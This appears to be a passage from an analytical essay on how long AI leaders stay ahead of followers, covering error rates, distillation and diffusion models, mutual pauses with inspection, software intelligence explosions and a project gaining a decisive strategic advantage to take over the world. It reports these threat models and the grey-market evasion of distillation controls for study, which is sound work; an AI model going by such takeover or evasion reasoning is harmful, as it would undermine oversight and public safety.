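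Two systems can have nearly the same accuracy while one makes many times more errors than the other. Suppose a question takes T tokens to answer, and the system gets each token right with probability e^(−L), where L is now only the removable loss. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, which is an idealisation, the system answers the whole question correctly with probability e^(−LT), so its error rate is about LT when errors are rare. Both developers' accuracy approaches 100%, but the follower's error rate is 1.9 times the leader's at the peak of the loss gap and 19 times the leader's in year 15. A student using the systems for homework would hardly notice the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, but a bank processing a million payments would have 1,000 errors with the first system and 100 with the second.

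Long tasks work the same way. If each step fails with probability ε and any failure ruins the task, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps at a 1% failure rate and 693 at 0.1%. The research organisation METR measures roughly this with its time horizon, the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time. On a task with a fixed number of steps, the follower eventually catches up, but the difference between the longest task the leader can do and the longest the follower can do keeps growing.

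Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a follower that was level with GPT-4 in March 2023, using METR's older estimate that the time horizon doubles every seven months. Their constants imply that in 2030 the leader would succeed on 98% of four-hour tasks and the follower on 65%. By 2040 the difference would be less than a percentage point, but the leader's time horizon would be about 8,000 times as long as the follower's, up from 38 times in 2030. They call these results stylised and don't offer them as forecasts. They also warn that performance on a meek measure can converge so slowly that, for years, the market looks as it would under a mighty one.

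In Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's model, the two systems' performance converges because both learn from the same fixed body of human text, and predicting that text takes a limited number of abilities. The researchers are uncertain whether the model holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a system things that aren't in the text. Developers have gained a lot from both kinds of training, so the model may apply least to the newest systems.

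Even within human text, average loss can hide a large difference in ability. Very few tokens involve elementary arithmetic, so learning to add barely lowers the average, even though a system has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens.

### Performance ceilings

On some tasks the leader runs out of room for useful improvement. Pilz and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A system reaches a technical ceiling when it has extracted everything useful from its training data. They note that researchers have found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment, and they think most applications are far from one. Practical ceilings, where further progress brings little benefit, are more common. For example, classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s. Similarly, a voice assistant that recognises a fixed list of commands doesn't improve when its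 model gets better at rare words.

A ceiling on performance stops the performance effect for the leader, but the access effect continues for everyone else. If the leader in the table reaches the ceiling in year 5, the follower reaches it in year 9.7, and from then on the two systems are equally good however much more the leader spends. The leader may still keep its customers for other reasons. Pilz and colleagues mention economies of scale and products that are inconvenient to leave, such as Google's chatbot once it is built into Google's search engine and office software.

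### Contests

In other settings a very small advantage is worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading, where being marginally faster can be enough to profit, and lawsuits, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. Fogelson and colleagues add a government contract that goes to whichever system scores highest. The leader's system is always slightly better, even if the gap tends to zero, so the leader wins every such contract unless luck affects the scores. In that case the follower wins some of them, and the value of the lead depends on how often.

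Board games are the best-studied case. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 systems to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same result would follow if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won.

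Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in the games Connect Four and Pentago. The expected score of player i against player j, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half, was

1 / (1 + (C_j / C_i)^0.55)

where C_i and C_j are the players' training compute. Twice the compute gives an expected score of 59%, and ten times gives 78%. They also found that a system's loss on positions from a perfect solver was a poor guide to how its strength grew, so even in these simple games loss was a bad measure of who would win.

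If the developers in the table met in a contest with the same exponent, the follower's expected score would be 33% after one year and 9% at the peak of the loss gap. It would then fall to 3% in year 5 and 0.1% in year 10, even as the loss gap closed. No one has shown that trading, litigation or cyberattacks follow the exponent of a board game, so the downward trend is more useful than the exact figures.

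Performance in a contest can also have a ceiling. In all three games, extra compute stopped helping once a system played perfectly. Jones needed less than three hours on a single graphics chip to reach that point on a 9 × 9 Hex board. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute required by seven, so reaching the ceiling in a complicated contest may take far more compute than anyone can afford.

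The effect of a lag also depends on whether the opponent improves. As Fogelson and colleagues note, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program is no more use against humans, though it can still beat other programs. Some dangerous uses of AI resemble the match against the human champion, because the target doesn't improve. A system becomes dangerous once it can reproduce a known software vulnerability, and followers' systems will eventually be able to. But an attacker facing defenders who use the leader's newest system may do worse every year even as its own tools improve.

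## Followers that learn from the leader, and leaders that slow down or stop

The basic bound treats the falling cost of a capability as a trend that no developer controls. But some of the fall comes from the leader's own discoveries, which followers copy. If the leader stops making discoveries, followers have less to copy and slow down, so a leader that halts may stay ahead for longer than the followers' lag suggests.

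Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. *The Imitation Trap*, an essay in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, describes the same worry inside China. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader.

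Followers also learn by hiring the leader's staff or working out its methods themselves. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that leading laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which sellers often offer to more buyers at much lower prices some months later.

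### Closing a share of the gap each month

Gan puts this learning into one equation. The follower's speed is

a + δG

where a is what its own research adds each month, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and moves quickly. Near the leader it has little to copy and relies on its own research.

Suppose the leader is 20 points ahead on some scale. Each month, the follower gains half a point from its own research and 10% of the gap from diffusion, which is 2 points, for a total of 2.5. If the leader also gains 2.5 points a month, the gap stays at 20 points and the follower stays 8 months behind.

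Now the leader halts. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G0 at the moment of the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G0 + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG0/a. Let u = δG0/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

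In the example, u is 4, so T* is 16 months, twice the lag. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first 8 months and needs another 8 to close the last 6 points. By the end it gains only about half a point a month.

The lag just before the halt, which Gan calls the raw lead, is the gap divided by the follower's speed, G0 / (a + δG0), provided that the follower was keeping pace. This equals G0 / (a(1 + u)). Dividing the catch-up time by it gives

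T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio depends only on u. It is close to 1 for a follower that copies almost nothing, because its speed hardly changes when the leader halts. It rises to 1.4 when diffusion contributes as much as the follower's own research, and to 2.6 when diffusion contributes ten times as much.

These results depend on the assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Suppose instead that the follower reproduces each discovery exactly eight months after the leader makes it. If the leader halted, the follower would work through the backlog at its old speed and catch up in eight months, even if it copied everything, so the leader would gain no extra time. The seven months it took to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2 are compatible with either assumption.

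### What a 12-month catch-up time implies

Nobody has measured a or δ for real developers. Gan works backwards from two numbers in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both numbers are judgments, given without a derivation.

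With a catch-up time of 12 months, each possible lag implies a value of u, and the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is u / (1 + u). As an illustration, the last column of the table gives the time the follower would need to close the same gap by its own research at a constant speed, with no diffusion.

| Lag when the leader halts | Catch-up time divided by lag | u | Progress from diffusion | Time by own research alone |
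|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 29 months |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

The percentages are therefore inferred from two judgments, not measured. They are also sensitive to the lag, which is uncertain. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range from 4 to 14. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the implied diffusion share is 70% for a lag of 7 months, 31% for 10 months and zero for 12 months. Someone who believed in the longer lags would probably also expect a longer catch-up time, so these figures show only how sensitive the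 share is to the lag.

The lag can also be estimated from compute. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should produce a lag of about 13 months. In the basic formula, that corresponds to a roughly thirteenfold yearly improvement in what the follower can do, counting the growth of its own compute. The institute estimates that distillation cuts the lag by about 6.5 months, and ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of learning together cut it by somewhat more.

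This estimate isn't enough to tell how long China would need to catch up after a halt. Suppose that without learning from the leader, the follower would advance at the same speed but 13 months behind, and that distillation has cut the lag to 6.5 months. If distilled abilities don't help the follower build its next model, it reaches the halted frontier only when its independent research gets there, after 13 months, which is close to the AI Futures Project's figure of a year. If everything it copied is a permanent head start, it continues at the same speed and needs only 6.5 months, the same as its current lag.

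### Own research with growing compute

Gan's full model drops the assumption of constant speeds. In it, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. Better models speed research up further. Gan fits the model to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and finds that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If both had the same capability on the same date, the follower's own research would run at 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could match the follower's speed with 1.7% of its own compute.

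That is a very weak follower by other estimates. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in total compute at about 9 to 1, and one leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. He estimates that the laboratory's advantage makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which agrees with Gan's rule that speed grows with the square root of compute.

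Gan's equation for a follower that copies nothing makes it possible to compare these figures. Let the follower be M months behind when both sides stop, let its research capacity be a fraction κ of the leader's, and let capacity grow at a rate γ per month. The leader did an amount of research proportional to 1 − e^(−γM) in the last M months before the halt. A follower that starts d months later does an amount proportional to κ e^(γd) (e^(γT) − 1) in T months. Both cover the same stretch of capability, so the effect of better models on research cancels out. Setting the two amounts equal gives

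T = (1/γ) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γM)) e^(−γd) / κ]

For a six-month lag and d = 0, Gan's fitted value of κ gives a catch-up time T of about 20 months, which diffusion shortens to 12. If the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, κ is 0.25 and T is about 13 months. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5, κ is 0.53 and T is less than 8 months. Diffusion would shorten both times. A catch-up time of a year is possible if the Institute for Progress is right about compute, though that leaves little room for diffusion after the halt. A year is too long if Parrack's ratio between laboratories is the relevant one, unless the follower gets much less research out of its compute than the leader does.

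Blocking diffusion would delay a follower less than its dependence on diffusion might suggest. In the constant-speed version with a six-month lag, cutting either the follower's own research or δ by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the full model, halving δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, even though diffusion supplied 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research keeps speeding up as its compute grows, which partly offsets the lost diffusion. Cutting the speed of that research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

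### A leader that slows down

A leader may slow down without stopping. If it advances at a constant speed v, the gap changes by

dG/dt = v − a − δG

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so it tends towards

G* = (v − a) / δ

If v is at least a, the follower never overtakes, because its gains from copying shrink to zero as the gap closes and its own research is no faster than the leader's. If v is less than a, G* is negative, so the gap passes through zero and the follower overtakes, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first.

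In the earlier example, the follower's own research adds half a point a month, and the leader gains 2.5 points a month. If the leader slows to 1.5 points a month, it stays ahead indefinitely, but the gap shrinks from 20 points towards 10. If the leader stops once the gap is close to 10, the follower catches up in 11 months, instead of the 16 it would need from a 20-point gap. If the leader instead slows from 2.5 points a month to 0.3, which is less than the follower's own research adds, the follower overtakes it after 24 months.

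A leader that slows down can therefore stay ahead and still lose most of the time it would have for responding to a surprise. In Gan's full model, a leader at full speed puts half of its compute into research, and if it halted at any point, the follower would need at least 9.9 months to catch up. A leader that puts only 2.5% into research still finishes first, but at one point the follower could catch up within 2.9 months of a halt. The leader needs a research share of at least 0.85% to keep its lead to the end, and at that share the follower draws level just as the leader finishes, in month 46.9. If the leader puts 0.5% into research and a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

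The 0.85% threshold looks generous to the leader because Gan's follower does so little research of its own. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5, the leader would need about 29% of its current research compute to match the follower's speed at equal capability. That still leaves room to slow down, but far less than in Gan's scenario. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down, since it could match Chinese research with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

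The catch-up time also depends on when the leader slows down. Gan tests a limit on monthly risk, which slows the leader most near the end of development, when its systems are most dangerous. At that point, a leader at full speed gains a lot of capability each month, so a delay loses much of the gap, and the catch-up time falls to 1.5 months. A constant research share of 5% spreads the delay over the whole period and keeps the catch-up time above 4.5 months.

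Leaders can also keep developing at full speed and release their models later. Suppose followers can copy only released models and the leader holds each one back for an extra w months. This lowers the released frontier by vw points, so the follower's speed falls to a + δ(G − vw) and the gap settles at (v − a)/δ + vw. Dividing by v shows that the lag behind the leader's best internal model grows by w months, while the lag behind its public models doesn't change. This is an illustration, but ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion, that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. The effect would be weaker in practice because thieves and staff who change employers don't have to wait for a release.

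### Mutual pauses

A leader that pauses alone can pause for at most as long as its rival takes to catch up. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, so the pause can last longer, and a 24-month pause lowers the probability to 7%. These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the probabilities are 94% for the 12-month pause and 79% for the 24-month one. The underlying risk figures are partly judgments from the AI Futures Project.

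During a mutual pause the capability gap stays fixed, but the time a follower would need to close it shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that breaks the agreement later starts from the same capability with more compute. In Gan's model, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if after one year, and 5.7 months if after two. The table shows what happens to a follower that is also six months behind but relies less on diffusion.

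| Follower | Cheats at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| No diffusion, the same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

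The time shrinks faster for followers lower in the table because the amount of knowledge available to copy stays the same during the pause, while a follower's own research gets faster with every new chip. For the same reason, a follower that is good at copying may be less of a threat to a long pause than one that is the same number of months behind but relies on its own research.

A country has to detect a secret advance and restart its own programme before the other country reaches the frozen frontier. Suppose inspectors need 10 months to discover a violation. That is soon enough on the first day of the pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too late a year into it, when the follower needs 8.6.

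More frequent monitoring can make up for a shorter catch-up time, but it costs more. Gan models a bargain in which each country pays for monitoring only up to the value it gets from the pause. The monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is inversely proportional to the catch-up time, so its cost rises as that time shrinks, until one of the countries prefers to race. With Gan's example payoffs, this happens in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, which Gan takes as given. It would shrink more slowly if companies bought fewer chips during a pause.

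Even after reaching the frozen frontier, a follower can lose the race. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader, which stays paused throughout. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule with three years of accumulated chips and still finishes first, in month 39.6. In this case, a secret advance helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers.

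### Evidence that could measure diffusion

The best evidence would come from a change in how much followers can copy while everything else stays the same. Something close to this began in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect outputs for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%. If diffusion supplies most of the followers' progress, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following months. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six.

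The follower's own research probably slowed at the same time. The American government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. In Gan's equation, a and δ would both have fallen, and we can't tell from the lag alone which mattered more. A 90% fall in harvested data also doesn't mean a 90% fall in δ, because followers may have other ways to learn from the leader. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through overseas proxies. It also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

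Comparing companies could separate the two effects. ByteDance banned distillation, while other laboratories in the same country continued it. If ByteDance's models fall behind theirs after adjusting for differences in chip supply, the gap would be an estimate of what distillation contributes. That estimate would not include the effect of ideas that spread through publications and staff.

Another option is to compare skills, because a developer can target particular skills through its choice of questions, according to CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Scharre's report. Chinese companies seem to have concentrated on programming. ChinaTalk cites a disclosure by Anthropic in which about 13 million of 16 million suspicious exchanges came from MiniMax, whose campaign focused on having models do coding tasks. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese models are also closest to American ones in coding.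 This is consistent with a large role for diffusion, although companies may simply have worked hardest on the skill that customers pay for.

Gan's equation also implies that a follower should gain faster when the gap is wide than when it is narrow, which existing data could test. Epoch AI measured lags of between 4 and 14 months, which is enough variation to look for the effect. But scaling01 notes that developers launch models only every few weeks or months, so the measured gap moves in jumps, and a few years of data may not be enough to estimate δ with any precision.

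Laboratory experiments could test whether diffusion fades near the frontier. Hindustan Times describes a study in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The small model started far behind the powerful one, where Gan's equation also predicts rapid learning. Repeating the experiment with models that start progressively closer to the powerful one would show whether the gains shrink in proportion to the gap, as the formula for T* assumes.

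## When AI speeds up the leader's own research

Once AI systems can do AI research, the developer with the best systems also has an advantage in research. That advantage might extend its lead, however quickly older capabilities get cheaper. People have argued about this for years, partly because they measured the lead in different units.

### Secret discoveries and calendar time

In a "soft takeoff", AI transforms the world like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many companies. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even in a soft takeoff one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its owner to take over the world. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, whereas many forecasters who expected a soft takeoff had concluded that no single company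 could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

He started from military history, judging that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years or even 0.3 years might give the same advantage that a 30-year lead once did.

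To show how one project could get that far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects, each able to use every published discovery plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets makes new discoveries fastest, so its stock of secrets also grows fastest, even if the other projects together discover far more. He expected the secrets to last because spies and departing staff would still leak them at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

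A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument. He had treated a lead in secret discoveries as if it were a lead in time. If the leader has 100 discoveries that nobody else has, and the rest of the field makes 100 a year, the field needs a year to catch up. If AI speeds the field up tenfold, the same 100 discoveries give a lead of only about five weeks, and a leader that wants to stay a year ahead needs 1,000 of them.

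He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot. The wind stands for published research, which helps everyone. A lead measured in calendar time therefore shrinks when the whole field speeds up, unless the leader withholds enough of its discoveries to offset the effect.

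Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive during a soft takeoff and that such leads are fairly common, but he no longer had a good reason to expect them to last. One reader replied that power may depend on the number of secret discoveries rather than the length of the lead in months, in which case a shrinking calendar lead would not weaken the leader. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better way to model it. Another reader suggested that secrets would be easier to keep if technology sped up and spying did not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough.

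His 2019 numbers also needed a correction that he did not mention. In his scenario, leaks cut the leader's margin to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of that period, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

### A six-month lead and three followers

An example shows how much the follower's response matters. Capability is measured in years of progress at the old pace. The leader is six months ahead when its AI systems begin to let it make three years of progress in one year.

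In the first case, the follower never speeds up. After a year the leader has gained three years of progress and the follower one, so the gap is 2.5 years.

In the second case, the follower speeds up when it reaches the capability that the leader had at the start. It gets there after six months, then moves at the leader's speed and makes 1.5 years of progress in the remaining six months. By the end of the year, the follower has made two years of progress and the gap is 1.5 years of progress, but the lag is still six months.

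In the third case, the leader's discoveries leak, and the follower reproduces each one three months after the leader makes it. The lag falls to three months, and the gap falls to nine months of progress at the old pace.

| Follower | Gap after a year, in old-pace progress | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Speeds up at the same capability | 1.5 years | 6 months |
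| Copies each discovery after three months | 9 months | 3 months |

The ten-month lag in the first row is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A follower that stays at the old pace needs another 2.5 years to reach the leader's present level.

The gap in the third row is half the gap in the second but still larger than the initial six months. If the follower needed only one month to copy each discovery, the gap would be three months of old-pace progress, so both the gap and the lag would be smaller than before the acceleration.

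### Selling the research system or keeping it

The second case assumes that the follower has to build its own research system, but it might be able to buy one. The economist Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raised this objection to the idea that self-improving AI would secure the American lead over China. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to train GPT-7, which helps to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models.

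The illustration can include this. Let w be the time, in years, between the leader starting to use its research system and the follower getting an equally good one. For w up to a year, the gap after one year, in years of old-pace progress, is

gap = 0.5 + 2w

and the lag is a third of that, because both developers now move at three times the old pace. If the leader sells the system on the day it starts using it, w is zero. The gap stays at six months of old-pace progress and the lag shrinks to two months. Each month that the leader keeps the system to itself adds two months of old-pace progress to the gap.

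The obvious reply to Whitfill is that the leader can choose w. It could run its best models internally and sell weaker ones, or models that are very good at a narrow range of tasks. It could also limit how much customers use a model, which would matter if research by AI takes a lot of compute. Whitfill doubted that a company could legally or technically stop a customer from using a model to compete with it. Withholding the model altogether avoids that problem, but its weights could still be stolen.

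A leader that keeps its best model back loses sales that would help pay for its chips. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could go without this revenue for about five years with money from investors, a parent company or a government. His example was DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

A follower that buys the system may gain less from it than the leader does, because it has fewer chips and can run fewer copies. If the follower gets the system on the first day but only doubles its speed, the gap after a year is 1.5 years, the same as if it had waited six months and then tripled its speed.

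There is one hint of how long w is now. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software on their own. Spending held at $150 to $165 a day into July 2026, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access in late July to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI used the model internally for a little over a month before releasing it. In the illustration, a delay of that length widens the gap by two to three months of progress at the old pace.

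### Conditions for a software intelligence explosion

The threefold speed in the illustration is constant, but AI research by AI might keep getting faster. Better software gives a developer more and better AI researchers, and they improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examined which effect would be stronger if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed.

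They estimated that the efficiency of language models had been doubling about every six months, midway between eight months for training and about four for running the models. They measured research effort by the number of researchers, which had probably grown more slowly. Each doubling of effort had therefore produced more than one doubling of efficiency. This suggests that progress would accelerate if AI did the research and the number of AI researchers doubled each time efficiency did.

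Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, puts this into an equation. The level of software, S, improves at the rate

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

L is the research labour of people or AI systems, and C is the compute for experiments. The exponent α gives the weight of research labour relative to compute. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and a is a constant.

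Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. With C fixed, dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). It rises as software improves only if λα is larger than β, so the condition for acceleration is

r = λα / β > 1

When r is 1, software grows at a constant rate. With λα at 0.5, for illustration, each doubling of software takes about 6% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 9% more if r is 0.8. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1. They also assume that r falls as software approaches a limit, where progress stops.

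Running the model many times with different inputs gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

### How much depends on the first jump

Acceleration explains less of the 60% than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They also assume that half of past progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed, which is below their median, would produce those six years of software progress in one year.

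The table compares their results with an illustration in which software progress jumps to a new speed and stays there until it reaches the limit. The illustration uses their range for the first jump, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Progress and time | Davidson and Houlden | Constant speed after the first jump |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 years in under 1 year | 60% | 60% |
| Over 10 years in under 1 year | 20% | roughly 10% |
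| Over 3 years in under 4 months | 40% | 20% |
| Over 10 years in under 4 months | 10% | 0% |

Acceleration matters for the extreme outcomes in the last three rows. The first row depends almost entirely on the size of the first jump, and the evidence for that size is mostly opinion. Five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be if a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which corresponds to 10 for software alone. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average was 14, or 28 for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median than either figure, but five people's guesses about a situation nobody has seen are weak evidence.

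### Doubts about the inputs

The equation assumes that extra research labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, with steadily diminishing returns. If experiments are indispensable, a company with a fixed number of chips and a million AI researchers would soon have most of the researchers waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with data, human judgement and the compute needed to run the AI researchers.

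They also note that past progress in algorithms depended on developers using increasing amounts of compute. A model that holds compute fixed should leave out the gains that came from this growth, and perhaps also those that came from buying better data, so r may be lower than the history of software progress implies. However, newer estimates of that progress are faster than Eth and Davidson's doubling every six months, which suggests a higher r.

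Research can also be hard to divide. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after AI has automated research. Such limits would mean a lower λ in Forethought's equation.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden would count that as about one year of progress, because effective training compute recently rose about tenfold a year. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a leader would gain at most about a year of progress from the explosion, and Davidson and Houlden's three-year and ten-year outcomes would be impossible. Davidson and Houlden expect at least six orders of magnitude of progress before software reaches its limits, but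 they call this the most uncertain of their inputs.

They also assume that no developer stops to study its systems, make them safe or check its legal risk, which shortens the explosion. Holding compute fixed has the opposite effect, because compute would probably keep growing. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

The limit on software matters as much to the follower as the speed of the explosion. At tenfold growth a year, the 2.5-year gap in the illustration's first case is about a 300-fold difference in effective compute. Normally, only a leader with vastly more money could open such a gap. But if a follower with equal compute automates its research six months after the leader, it also reaches the software limit six months after the leader. The gap would then close after a few months, unless the leader had used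 that time to gain something the follower couldn't copy.

### A temporary gap that becomes permanent

The leader could earn income from a temporary lead and use that income to buy more chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when this would let a leading economy pull away from a following one permanently. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely.

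Sytsma tracks three gaps, each the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. X is the gap in the quality of AI technology, Z is the gap in how widely the two economies use AI, and H is the gap in hardware. The leader starts with an advantage of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. After that, the gaps change as follows:

dX/dt = λx X + β Z

dZ/dt = ρ X + λz Z − τ × max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = μ Y + λh H

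Y is the income gap, which follows from the other gaps. Each λ is a gap's effect on itself and is negative if the gap tends to close, for instance because the follower copies the leader's technology. (This λ is unrelated to the λ in Forethought's equation.) The model has three links between the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, τ slows the spread, and H replaces Z in the first equation.

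The gaps can diverge in three ways. The first is an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma defines as a positive λx. A larger technology gap then causes the gap to grow further.

In the second, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel, every gap would close by itself, but the links between technology and use are strong enough to overcome this. While hardware is plentiful, it happens when

βρ > λx λz

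If λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the gaps grow about 10% a year.

The third way is a loop in which income pays for hardware when hardware is scarce. If money for investment moves quickly, the condition is

βμ > λx (λh + μ)

With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to be above 0.6.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and classified them after 20 simulated years.

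| Outcome after 20 years | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps tend to close | 844 | 21% |
| Gaps tend to grow, income gap below 100-fold | 1,132 | 28% |
| Income gap of at least 100-fold | 2,024 | 51% |
| – with an intelligence explosion | 1,942 | 49% |
| – through income and hardware | 80 | 2% |
| – through the development flywheel | 2 | under 0.1% |

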